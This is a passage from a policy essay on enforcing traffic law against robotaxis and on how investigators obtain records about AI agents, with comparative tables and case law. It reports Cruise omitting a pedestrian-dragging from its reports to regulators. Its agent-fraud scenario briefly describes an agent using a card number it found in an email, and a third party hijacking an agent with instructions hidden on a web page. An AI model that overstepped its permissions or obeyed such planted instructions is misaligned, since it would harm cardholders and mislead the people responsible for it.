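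The notice carries no fixed fine, although news reports often call it a ticket. According to a DMV spokesman quoted by the Miami Herald, the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour, and the DMV decides what remedy, if any, is necessary. California State Assembly staff found it unclear what the DMV would do. An analysis of the bill had raised the same problem before it passed and noted that manufacturers had no stated right to contest a notice. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* quotes that analysis and the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, which complained that officers had received a form when they needed the power to fine.

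The only consequence the memo specifies is for late filing. If a manufacturer misses the 72-hour or 24-hour deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. The DMV can also act against dangerous driving under its general powers, but no rule specifies a response to a particular number of notices or kind of violation.

### A ticket on the windscreen

The weakest part of the procedure is that it relies on the manufacturer to report the notices it receives. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and California State Assembly staff could not tell how an officer would check that a notice had arrived. A company seems more likely to leave out a notice through carelessness than to conceal it deliberately. Concealment would be a big risk, since the officer knows about the notice and the company can lose its permit for giving the DMV misleading information.

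A paper ticket left on a driverless car can go unread. Maxwell describes a Waymo driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket on its windscreen. An officer had left the ticket there in the usual way, which relies on a driver returning to the car and reading it. The car drove off without anyone doing so, and Waymo's staff may not have learned of the ticket until the car reached a depot or the city sent a bill.

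The city can still collect a parking fine after this kind of mishap because it has its own record and can collect through its programme for fleets. The DMV has no such backup for a notice of noncompliance. The notice's deadline also runs from "receipt", which the memo does not define. If receipt happens when the officer puts the notice in the car, a 24-hour deadline could expire while the car is still carrying passengers. If it happens only when a cleaner opens the compartment, a report about dangerous driving could be delayed by days. A conversation between the officer and the remote operator would establish when the company received the notice, but the memo makes that conversation optional. It would be simpler for the officer to send electronic copies to both the company and the DMV.

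There seems to be no public record of how many notices officers have issued since 1 July, or of what the DMV did about them. The California DMV lists notices among the data that manufacturers must report, so it should be able to produce a figure. Comparing companies fairly would also require the number of miles each fleet drives, which the DMV collects, because a company with ten times as many cars will attract more notices even if its software drives equally well. Phil Ting, who wrote AB 1777, expected the DMV to use this information to adjust permits when problems recur, according to Land Line's *California governor signs into law rule on autonomous vehicle violations* (2024). Five months after 1 July, people outside the DMV cannot tell whether it is doing so.

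### Other people to cite

Other governments have chosen different addressees:

| Place | Who answers for the violation | Who pays | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer | Nobody, as there is no set fine | Since July 2026 |
| Texas | The owner of the driving system | The owner | Yes |
| Arizona | The person or company operating the vehicle | The operator | Yes |
| United Kingdom | The licensed operator | The operator, if the regulator fines it | Not fully; planned for 2027 |
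| Germany | No single equivalent; a "technical supervisor" oversees the car | Unclear for an ordinary traffic fine | Since 2021 |

Texas traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator. In practice, Austin's municipal court addresses the citation to the car's registered owner. For a Waymo, these are the same company, but they might not be for a privately owned car that runs on a manufacturer's software. If the software ran a red light, the car's owner could fairly object to paying the fine.

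Austin also shows that identifying who should receive a citation is only part of the process. An officer can ticket a human driver in a few minutes, but for a driverless car the officer must swear an affidavit describing the violation and submit it to the court. Lieutenant William White, of the city's autonomous vehicle task force, told council members in April 2026 that this was "more time-consuming and cumbersome". The court must then work out which company representative to summon and deal with the company's lawyers, and it has few ways to make a company comply. Austin police had issued six such citations when Axios asked in June. Texas has since begun requiring companies to obtain state authorisation before operating driverless cars, but the new rules do not mention citations.

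Texan officers can issue a citation that carries a penalty, but it takes too long, while the quicker Californian citation carries no penalty. Adding a fine to the Californian form would not be difficult in principle, because the company's name and address are already on file and nobody needs to be arrested.

Arizona's rule is similar to Texas's. An officer can cite the operator of a driverless vehicle, but the citation still has to get from the roadside to a company office.

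Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the test is whether a human driver who did what the car did would have committed an offence, which mostly avoids the question of what the software intended. When a car carries no one responsible for driving it, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, and the regulator can fine that operator or order it to put things right. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

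Germany requires a driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres that its software proposes. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that someone fills this role. The police therefore have a person to contact, which is valuable in an emergency. But the role is a poor basis for punishment, because the supervisor may have had no chance to prevent a turn that the software made in half a second.

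### What parking tickets have changed

Parking tickets provide the best evidence on whether penalties change how a driverless fleet behaves, because cities have issued thousands of them and collected most of the fines. The rising count in San Francisco means little unless it is adjusted for the fleet's growth, which can be done roughly.

Waymo's parking tickets rose from about 80 a week in 2025 to about 145 a week between January and mid-July 2026 (roughly 80%). Over about the same period, its Bay Area fleet grew from more than 800 cars to more than 1,200 (about 50%), according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Tickets per car therefore seem to have risen by about a fifth, and there is no sign that a year and a half of fines made the cars park better. The estimate is crude, because the fleet figures are snapshots of a wider area than the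 city and each car may be making more trips than before.

The tickets also cluster in a few places, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). Waymo received 577 of its 8,309 tickets from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf. Another 369 came from 150 Beach Street and 288 from a stretch of Drumm Street in the Financial District, so these three places account for about 15% of Waymo's San Francisco total. About a quarter of the tickets were for stopping in stands reserved for particular vehicles, such as buses.

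Waymo's 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street cost it about $66,000, slightly more than its fines for the whole city in 2024. A human driver who got a second ticket there would probably start stopping round the corner. Waymo could make its whole fleet do so by changing a map, which gives it more control than a taxi firm has over its drivers. Perhaps the right employee never saw the pattern, or perhaps Waymo saw it and decided that passengers at Fisherman's Wharf were worth the money. The area has little legal kerb space, and human drivers stop illegally there too, though they can watch for a traffic warden. Waymo told Electrek that it is working on the problem with the city.

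The repetition is even clearer in Austin. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, which relays city records obtained by the Wall Street Journal, reports that 64 of the 83 tickets were for parking in tow-away zones. The fines totaled $9,325, of which Waymo had paid $7,433 by 15 July 2026. The largest was $519, for stopping in a space reserved for disabled drivers. These figures call for some caution because the reported categories add up to more than 83, and Axios obtained a count of only 20 tickets for Waymo from November 2024 to the end of May 2026. It is unclear why the counts differ. By either count, Waymo's tickets are a tiny share of the about 210,000 parking tickets Austin issues each year.

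Parking violations are minor, and a company might reasonably put more effort into preventing dangerous driving than into avoiding $115 fines, so the record on school buses is a harder test.

### School buses, before and after the fix

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus. Schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to the French-language site Ecolo Auto (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The Austin figure is about three times the number of moving citations of all kinds that the city's police had given to driverless cars by June.

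A Waymo car might slow down or stop for a school bus as it should, then drive past while the lights were still flashing. Waymo told NHTSA that it finished installing a software fix on every affected car on 17 November 2025. It filed a formal recall on 10 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The update was therefore installed before the recall was filed, whereas owners can take months to bring their cars to a garage for a mechanical defect.

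The fix does not seem to have worked well enough. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to a Reuters story on a Houston radio station's site (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). NHTSA has not disclosed the total number of incidents.

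The fix may have reduced violations even though most of them came after it. Waymo's fleet was growing, and the period after 17 November may have contained more school days than the period before, so the rate per mile could have fallen while the count rose. Changing how the software recognises buses also would not prevent every violation, since one followed bad advice from a remote assistant.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees it and files the paperwork. NHTSA will need the cars' records to determine how often they still pass school buses illegally.

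The case weakens both sides of the argument about tickets. Local citations evidently did not fully solve the problem, but neither did a federal recall, and NHTSA took almost a year after the fix to open a formal review of whether it had worked.

### Restricting the permit

The DMV can enforce its rules by stopping a robotaxi company from operating. Until April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which was too drastic for most problems, and by June 2026 it had acted against two companies, according to California State Assembly staff. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021.

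In August 2023, Cruise's driverless cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV had no penalty milder than taking away the company's permits, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits amid claims that the company had paused the crash video before the dragging. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

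The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules, adopted in April 2026, give it more options. The DMV may cut the number of cars in a given area, limit the places, road types or weather in which they drive, shorten their hours, or require a staff member on board. It must normally give the company 30 days' written notice before acting, and the company can ask for a hearing. If the DMV decides that the cars pose an "imminent hazard", it can impose a restriction at once. To get the restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing, to the DMV's satisfaction, that it has dealt with the problem.

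The DMV can also immediately suspend any vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving software. But a company that updates its cars wirelessly can finish the remedy before it files the recall, as Waymo did with the school buses. That leaves few vehicles for the DMV to suspend under this power, even if the remedy later proves inadequate.

In November 2026 the DMV used its power to act at once and barred Waymo from every freeway in California, effective 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. The DMV objected to "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action.

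The problem was "recurring" in that Waymo had already recalled its software in June, after 13 incidents in construction zones around Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. It had kept its cars off highways until an update was ready, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). The recall was the fleet's sixth, according to *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges). Waymo must have considered the problem solved when it let the cars return.

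The ban was broader than a citation. It applied to every Waymo that might meet a construction zone on a California freeway, whereas notices for the three cars near Burlingame would have described only three incidents. It took effect one day after a local television station shared the video from Interstate 280. Before Waymo can return, it must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. In the meantime, it may continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

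The order also had effects outside California. Waymo paused freeway driving across the country while it evaluated its performance. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Parking tickets have not had a comparable effect, though Waymo may have had its own safety or legal reasons for the wider pause.

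It is unclear whether the new notices contributed. Paoletto does not mention one in describing the DMV's reasons, and the DMV could have learned of both incidents from the Highway Patrol or the news. If so, the DMV acted in November because the violations were spectacular and somebody filmed them. Notices are supposed to alert the DMV to violations that don't attract that kind of attention, such as a car rolling through stop signs on quiet streets.

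### A $115 ticket and a lost day

Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gazetteer SF that the price of a ticket "is nothing to Waymo". A rough calculation supports him. If each of Waymo's 1,200 Bay Area cars makes 20 paid trips a day at an average of $20 (both guesses, not company figures), it earns $400 a day. At the 2026 rate, parking fines cost about $2 per car per day, or 0.5% of that revenue.

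Taking one car off the road for a day would cost Waymo as much as three or four tickets. Removing a tenth of the fleet for a day would cost $48,000, or about 417 tickets. If the DMV got Waymo to halve its fleet, as it did with Cruise, the company would lose $240,000 a day. In four days, it would lose more than the $957,008 San Francisco charged it in parking fines over a year and a half.

These figures are lost revenue. The lost profit would be smaller because idle cars use less electricity and need less cleaning, and the remaining cars would pick up some of the passengers the idle ones would have carried. If those effects halved the cost, a restriction would take eight days instead of four to cost as much as the fines. A ticket would matter as much as even a short restriction only if the assumptions were wrong by a very large factor.

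California should not necessarily replace tickets with restrictions, because a restriction also takes cars away from passengers who did nothing wrong. Halving a fleet over an illegal U-turn would be disproportionate. Many violations deserve a penalty stronger than a form but short of a ban. SB 1246 will add fines from July 2028 for long obstructions of emergency crews, but not for ordinary bad driving.

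People who want larger fines point out that a human driver who misreads a junction makes the mistake in one car, while a software update that introduces the same misreading may repeat it in thousands until an engineer notices. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol of the San Bruno police says he wants companies to meet the same standard as human drivers. Waymo's 577th ticket at North Point Street presumably cost about the same as its first, whereas a human who keeps breaking the law pays more at each insurance renewal and can eventually lose their licence.

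The opposing view is that fines were designed for people, who may drive more carefully after being fined. A $115 fine paid by the manufacturer does not fix a car's software. Someone has to find the fault, change the code and test the change. Recalls and permit conditions address that work directly, and a regulator can hold a fleet back until the company has evidence that the change worked. Koopman's position is close to this. He told Rodriguez that "just keeping score" might be enough to motivate a company, and that what happens after a citation matters more than whether it carries a fine.

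The second view seems stronger on how software gets fixed, but it assumes the company will assign engineers to the problem. The parking record suggests that a company can leave an obvious, repeated and easily corrected fault alone when doing so costs little. A fine could help if it were large enough to justify a week of an engineer's time.

The simplest way to scale a fine would be to multiply it by the number of cars that run the same software. For a fleet of 4,000, a $115 ticket would become $460,000. A fine that large would get the company's attention, but it would punish the company for thousands of violations that never happened. The fine would also be the same whether the fault appears only at one unusual junction or everywhere.

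A fine that rises when the same fault recurs would be fairer. The first fine would be small and serve mainly as a warning. The company would have a reasonable time to correct the fault, perhaps a month for a parking violation and a few days for one involving a school bus, and each repetition after that would cost more. After a set number of repetitions, the DMV would have to consider a restriction, much as it does for a human driver with too many violations. This would penalize companies for failing to correct faults, which is what critics mostly object to, without raising fines for companies that correct them promptly. Deciding whether two violations share a cause would require the cars' data, and companies would sometimes dispute the answer.

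Before California could safely add such a scheme to the present notice, the police would need to file their copy with the DMV, because at present the company itself sends the notice to the DMV. That is tolerable while notices carry no penalty, but if the tenth notice for the same fault cost $50,000 or led to a smaller fleet, the company would have a strong reason to withhold it.

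## Obtaining an agent's records

California's police depend on robotaxi companies to pass on the notices that officers write about the companies' own cars. Investigators depend on the companies even more for evidence, because a company usually holds the only complete record of what a car's sensors detected and how its software responded. An online agent's record may be split among several companies and the user.

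### Five ways to get a record

The main US law on getting records from online services is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, codified as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (U.S. Code, 2018). It limits what a service may disclose about its customers and sets out how the government can demand more. The table lists the government's options roughly from the fastest to the most intrusive. Its times are estimates because the Act sets no general deadline for a reply.

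| Tool | What it takes | What it yields | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | A request from a government body, with no judge | Nothing yet; the provider must keep what it has | Takes effect on receipt |
| Emergency disclosure | The provider believes in good faith that someone may die or suffer serious injury | Messages or customer records that relate to the emergency | Hours |
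| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation, usually with no judge | Name, address, session times, network addresses, means of payment | Days to weeks |
| Court order | Specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the customer, but generally not the contents of messages | Weeks |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, which a judge must find | Contents, such as messages, files and instructions | Days to weeks |

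A preservation request lasts 90 days, and the government can renew it for another 90, according to the text published by J. J. Keller. The request gives police time to use the slower tools, but it can't recover logs the provider has already deleted, so police should send one as soon as they know which company to ask.

Emergency disclosure is the only way to obtain a message within hours without a judge, but the provider may refuse. The Act permits disclosure of customer records and, under the section reproduced by FindLaw, of message contents. The U.S. Code (2010) requires the Attorney General to tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received such voluntary disclosures from. Fraudsters forge emergency requests because such requests work so quickly.

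*Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (U.S. Code) requires a warrant for messages that a communications service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, the statute says a subpoena or court order can be enough if the government notifies the customer. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email of any age, and police now generally get one. *Backup preservation* (U.S. Code) also lets the government make a provider copy the contents within two business days, without telling the customer. *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (U.S. Code) applies these duties to everything within a provider's control, including data on servers abroad.

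Private litigants have fewer options. A company suing over an agent's purchases can't use a civil subpoena to make a provider hand over a customer's messages, because the Act bars the provider from disclosing them. The company has to demand them from the customer, who may have deleted them.

It's unclear how well the Act fits AI agents. It covers services that carry messages and services that store or process data for the public, and a company that runs agents for its customers seems to be the second kind. But if a company only processes data, the Act protects that data only when the company has no right to use the contents for other purposes. Many AI companies reserve the right to train their models on what users write, so they might fall outside the part of the Act that protects contents, though the Constitution might still require a warrant.

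### What a robotaxi records

A robotaxi company could have at least five kinds of record about a single trip:

- Camera video shows the street around the car and often the cabin.
- Sensor logs hold the car's speed, braking and steering, and the objects that the software identified around it.
- Remote-assistance records show what the car asked, what the assistant saw and what the assistant answered.
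- Ride records link an account to a pick-up point, a destination and a payment.
- A crash recorder stores the sensor data from before a collision.

Only the crash recorder has a detailed data retention requirement. The California DMV requires a recorder, separate from any that other laws require, that captures at least the 30 seconds before a collision. It must store the data in a read-only format until someone extracts them with an external device, and the data must be kept for three years after the collision. The rule does not cover incidents without a collision, so when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, the recorder may hold nothing. The exchange between the car and its remote assistant would then probably be the best evidence of why the car stayed there.

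Street video from a self-driving car mostly falls outside the Stored Communications Act, because the company operating the car records it for its own purposes and it isn't a customer's message. The company can volunteer the video or hand it over in response to an ordinary subpoena, unless the Constitution requires more. Police have often used warrants anyway. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had served search warrants for video from Waymo's cars. One of the San Francisco cases was the murder of an Uber driver, where detectives had noticed Waymo cars driving through the area. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo car that showed a hit-and-run by a human driver.

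In both of those cases, the robotaxi had only recorded events as it passed, and Waymo had little to lose by cooperating. The company has more to lose when its own car is at fault.

### Location searches after Chatrie

On 29 June, the Supreme Court made warrants more important for some fleet records in *Chatrie v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres. This is called a geofence warrant, and it is unrelated to the geofencing messages that keep robotaxis out of an area. Google first supplied anonymous locations for a one-hour period, then two hours of movements for a smaller group, and finally three names, including that of Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

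The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data wasn't a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and that Chatrie had given the data to Google anyway. A five-justice majority rejected both arguments. They held that the amendment applies however little data the police take, and that people don't give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held it invalid because it let officers choose whose movements and names to uncover without going back to the magistrate. Police can still act without a warrant if an emergency is urgent enough.

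The case was about phones, so its effect on robotaxis has to be inferred. A passenger's trip history seems the most likely to need a warrant, because it comes from ordinary use of a phone app and because a drop-off outside a clinic or a defence lawyer's office reveals the kind of visit the Court wanted to protect. A company could argue that a taxi ride reveals much less than a phone that logs its position every two minutes, but the Court was unwilling to exempt small amounts of data.

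An empty car's location history reveals nobody's movements, so police could probably get it with a subpoena. Street video is harder to classify. The majority distinguished a 1983 case in which police had followed a car with a radio beeper, partly because that car was on public roads in plain view. By that reasoning, a single clip of a public street needs no warrant. But searching a month of video from all of Waymo's more than 1,200 Bay Area cars for one person's face would be much closer to the "tireless and absolute surveillance" that the Court described. A cautious detective would ask for video from a few named streets over a short period, and get a warrant for anything broader.

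### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) gives the fullest official account of what Cruise then told federal regulators. On a video call with NHTSA the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described the crash but didn't mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of a crash. It again left out the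 dragging, although the form called for details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it did not add the dragging to that report or to another it filed ten days after the crash.

The video that Cruise initially showed California's regulators ended when the car first stopped, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained at the time that it had shown the DMV the whole video.

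Three authorities penalised the company for what it had failed to disclose:

| Authority | Payment | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Settlement of allegations that Cruise covered up the incident |
| NHTSA | $1,500,000 | Corrective action plan and quarterly meetings for two years, with an optional third |
| Justice Department | $500,000 | Prosecution deferred for three years; safety compliance programme and annual reports |

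Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the first figure, and the Products Liability Law Reporter gives the terms of the NHTSA settlement. The payments total $2,112,500, a little more than twice what San Francisco charged Waymo in parking fines over a year and a half. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the payments did. Cruise also suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, Newsday reported.

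NHTSA had the evidence within a day of the crash. But a regulator that receives a video and a written summary will naturally use the summary to decide what to look for, and Cruise had written the summary. The settlement still relied partly on Cruise to identify its own incomplete reports. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise represents that it checked all its earlier crash reports in good faith and found four that needed more detail.

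The crash recorder might not have helped, because California's rule covers the 30 seconds before a collision and the dragging happened afterwards. Requiring the recorder to run until someone has checked the car would be a modest change, and would cover the period when an injured person may be under a driverless car.

### The DMV's power to ask

The DMV's April 2026 rules let it request information about an incident instead of waiting for the company's report. It can send a "Preliminary Information Notice" or a "Request for Information", either of which can require video, coordinates, the software version, a description of the cause and a list of every similar incident. A credible report from another agency or a member of the public can trigger a notice, as can a video on a public website. A company that ignores the DMV or sends misleading information can lose its permit, and the DMV can skip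 the usual notice period if the company has misrepresented the safety of its driving software.

With these powers, the DMV could have demanded the complete video and the driving data in October 2023, and the list of similar incidents would have made it harder for Cruise to treat the crash as a single unlucky event.

The deadline is weak, however. A company must make a "good faith effort" to answer within a reasonable time, although the California DMV can ask for available information sooner if it suspects an imminent hazard. An earlier draft set fixed deadlines, but the DMV removed them after commenters said companies needed longer to investigate. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' trade group, objected that answering a preliminary notice within 24 hours would require analysis and coordination among dozens of staff around the world.

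The Alliance had a good point about analysis, but copying a video file doesn't take dozens of people. The DMV could have required the raw video and logs within 24 hours and allowed several weeks for the explanation. It would then have had the evidence before the company settled on an account of what happened.

Even a well-drafted request can cover only incidents the DMV has heard about, and the company's staff still choose which files match it. The DMV could test their choices by occasionally requesting records of an incident it has already documented from police body-camera footage.

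### The records of an online agent

An online agent's conduct involves more companies than a robotaxi's. Its user may have an account with one company, which pays another to use its model, and the agent may then use the services of shops, banks and email providers.

| Record | Likely holders | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The operator, the model provider, the user's device | What the user asked for |
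| Tool calls (the agent's requests to other services) | The operator and each service that received one | What the agent did |
| Delegated permissions | The identity provider and the operator | What the user allowed |
| Model version and the operator's standing instructions | The operator and the model provider | Whether a recent change caused the behaviour |
| Timestamps and network addresses | Almost everyone involved | The order of events and where requests came from |

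An agent ID that appeared in all these records would make them much easier to match. Without one, investigators must line up timestamps from companies whose clocks and log formats may differ.

Tool calls don't fit neatly into the Stored Communications Act's distinction between the contents of a message and other records. The fact that an agent contacted a shop at two in the morning looks like an ordinary connection record, which police can get with a court order. The text of the purchase order it sent to the shop looks like contents, which generally need a warrant. Getting a warrant for both is safest, though it takes more work.

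### AI conversations in court

Conversations with an AI system may not be confidential, although users sometimes assume they are. Bradley Heppner, the defendant in a securities fraud case, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare documents analysing his legal position. He did so after receiving a grand jury subpoena, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home. On 10 February 2026 the judge ruled that prosecutors could read them, and he gave his reasons a week later (Rakoff, *United States v. Heppner*, 2026).

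Heppner invoked attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Judge Rakoff rejected both claims because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use it. Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections* explains that Anthropic's privacy policy also counted against him, because it allowed the company to train its models on what users write and to disclose their data to third parties, including regulators.

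The *Heppner* ruling is narrow. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists several questions it left open, including whether the result would change if a lawyer had told the client to use the AI system or if the system had not been open to the public. A week earlier, in *Warner*, a federal court in Michigan had protected the ChatGPT material of a litigant who was representing herself. The two decisions can be reconciled. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (NDNY Federal Court Bar Association) stresses that Heppner had lawyers and acted without their direction, whereas someone with no lawyer has to prepare their own case.

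Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They point out that, by its reasoning, a defendant could lose the privilege just for using an AI translator to talk to their own lawyer.

*Heppner* is also in tension with *Chatrie*, decided four months later. Judge Rakoff gave weight to Heppner's having shared his words with a company, while the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that sharing data with a company in the ordinary course of using a phone doesn't end a person's privacy. The two cases apply different legal tests, so both can stand. A prosecutor who wants an agent's conversation log should assume that *Heppner* makes it usable in court once police have it, and that *Chatrie* strengthens the case for getting a warrant first.

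A court can also force a company to keep conversations that its users have deleted. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased, normally within 30 days. The order came in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, almost all of them from people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

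### Ten days, or eight hours, in Europe

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation sets the deadlines that the American law lacks. Since 18 August 2026, it has let authorities in one member state send an order directly to a service provider in another. Previously they usually had to ask the other country's authorities for help, which could take months. A companion directive requires providers that offer services in the EU, including American companies, to designate an office or legal representative there to receive the orders.

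The addressee must supply the data within ten days ordinarily, and within eight hours in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life. Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days and can extend that by 30 days. A prosecutor can order a provider to disclose a customer's identity, but a judge must approve an order for the contents of messages. Orders for contents are generally limited to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

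The Regulation covers communications services and services for which storing users' data is a defining component. An assistant that keeps its user's files and history is probably covered, but an agent that carries out a task and keeps nothing might not be, and it would have little to disclose.

### A purchase at two in the morning

Suppose an agent uses a stolen card at 02:00 to buy a $2,400 camera from an American online shop. A Californian operator runs the agent on its servers and rents the model from another company. The cardholder sees the charge at 08:00 and calls the bank, and the police have a report by 10:00. The dates below are estimates for a police force that moves quickly.

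| Holder | What it can supply | By when | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The charge, its time and the shop's name | Same morning | The cardholder's request |
| Shop | The order, delivery address, network address and any signature | Same day | Voluntary |
| Operator | The customer's name, payment details and session times | One to three weeks | Subpoena |
| Identity provider | The permissions that the customer gave the agent | Two to four weeks | Court order |
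| Operator or model provider | The instructions and the full tool calls | Two to four weeks | Warrant |

The police should send preservation requests to the operator, the identity provider and the model provider on the first day. They can't use emergency disclosure, because only money is at stake. For the same reason, the ten-day limit would apply if the operator were in the EU and a member state were investigating. The most urgent step is for the shop to hold the parcel, which needs no legal process.

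When an AI agent buys a camera with a stolen card, the bank's and the shop's records show that the purchase was fraudulent, but not who was to blame. The user may have told the agent to use the stolen card, or may have only asked for a camera, and the agent found someone else's card number in an email and used it. A third party may also have hijacked the agent with instructions hidden on a web page. The shop would see an identical order in each case, so the police need the agent's instructions and tool calls to work out what happened.

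Those are also the records most likely to disappear. If the operator deletes its logs after 30 days and the cardholder notices the charge on day 35, a preservation request will arrive too late. The police could probably still identify the customer, because companies keep billing details longer. But an innocent customer would have lost the evidence that could clear them.

If the user runs the agent on a private machine, no operator has a log. The shop's record of a network address may lead to a home internet provider, which can supply a name in response to a subpoena. The police would then need a warrant to search the home and seize the computer, like the one the FBI used to seize Heppner's documents. If the agent relies on a company's model, that company may have the recent exchanges. If the agent uses an open model on the same computer, the only complete log could be on a disk the user has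 encrypted or wiped. Wiping the disk to obstruct an investigation is a crime, but it may be hard to prove what the log contained.

### How long to keep the logs

Requiring operators to keep everything for years would be the simplest remedy, but it would probably also lead to more demands for the data. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 Google moved the location data onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The change protected hundreds of millions of people who had never been near a robbery, but it also removed a way of solving some robberies.

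An agent's log could be more revealing than a location history, because people give agents access to their email, calendars and bank accounts. Thieves could steal a large archive of such logs, and a litigant could demand it, as the publishers demanded OpenAI's.

As a reasonable compromise, operators could keep a short record of an agent's actions for about a year, showing the time, the service contacted, the permission used and the model version, and delete most conversations after 30 days. They could also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each conversation, so that a user who had saved a copy could later prove it was unaltered. Police should need a warrant even for the short record, which would be sensitive because it might show, for example, an appointment at a clinic.

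Payments justify an exception to the normal deletion schedule. American credit card customers generally have 60 days from the statement to dispute a charge, and the statement may come a month after the purchase. An operator that kept the instructions behind each payment for four months would cover that period with about a month to spare, and could still delete the rest of the user's conversations on schedule.

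Rules for keeping robotaxi records should distinguish incidents from ordinary driving. California already requires a company to tell passengers about personal information that it collects beyond what safe driving requires, or to make that information anonymous. But pedestrians and people in other cars get no notice and have no practical way to avoid the cameras. Companies should be able to delete most street video within days. After a collision, police stop or blocked emergency vehicle, they should keep the video, sensor logs and remote-assistance records covering the time from several minutes before the incident until someone has dealt with the scene. Three years, the period California requires for crash data, would be a sensible time to keep all of these records.

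## Serving and enforcing orders against online agents

Records can show who was behind an agent, but someone the agent is still harming mainly wants it to stop. The London brand owner in the counterfeit-handbag example had a judge's order but nobody to serve it on.

### From complaint to compliance

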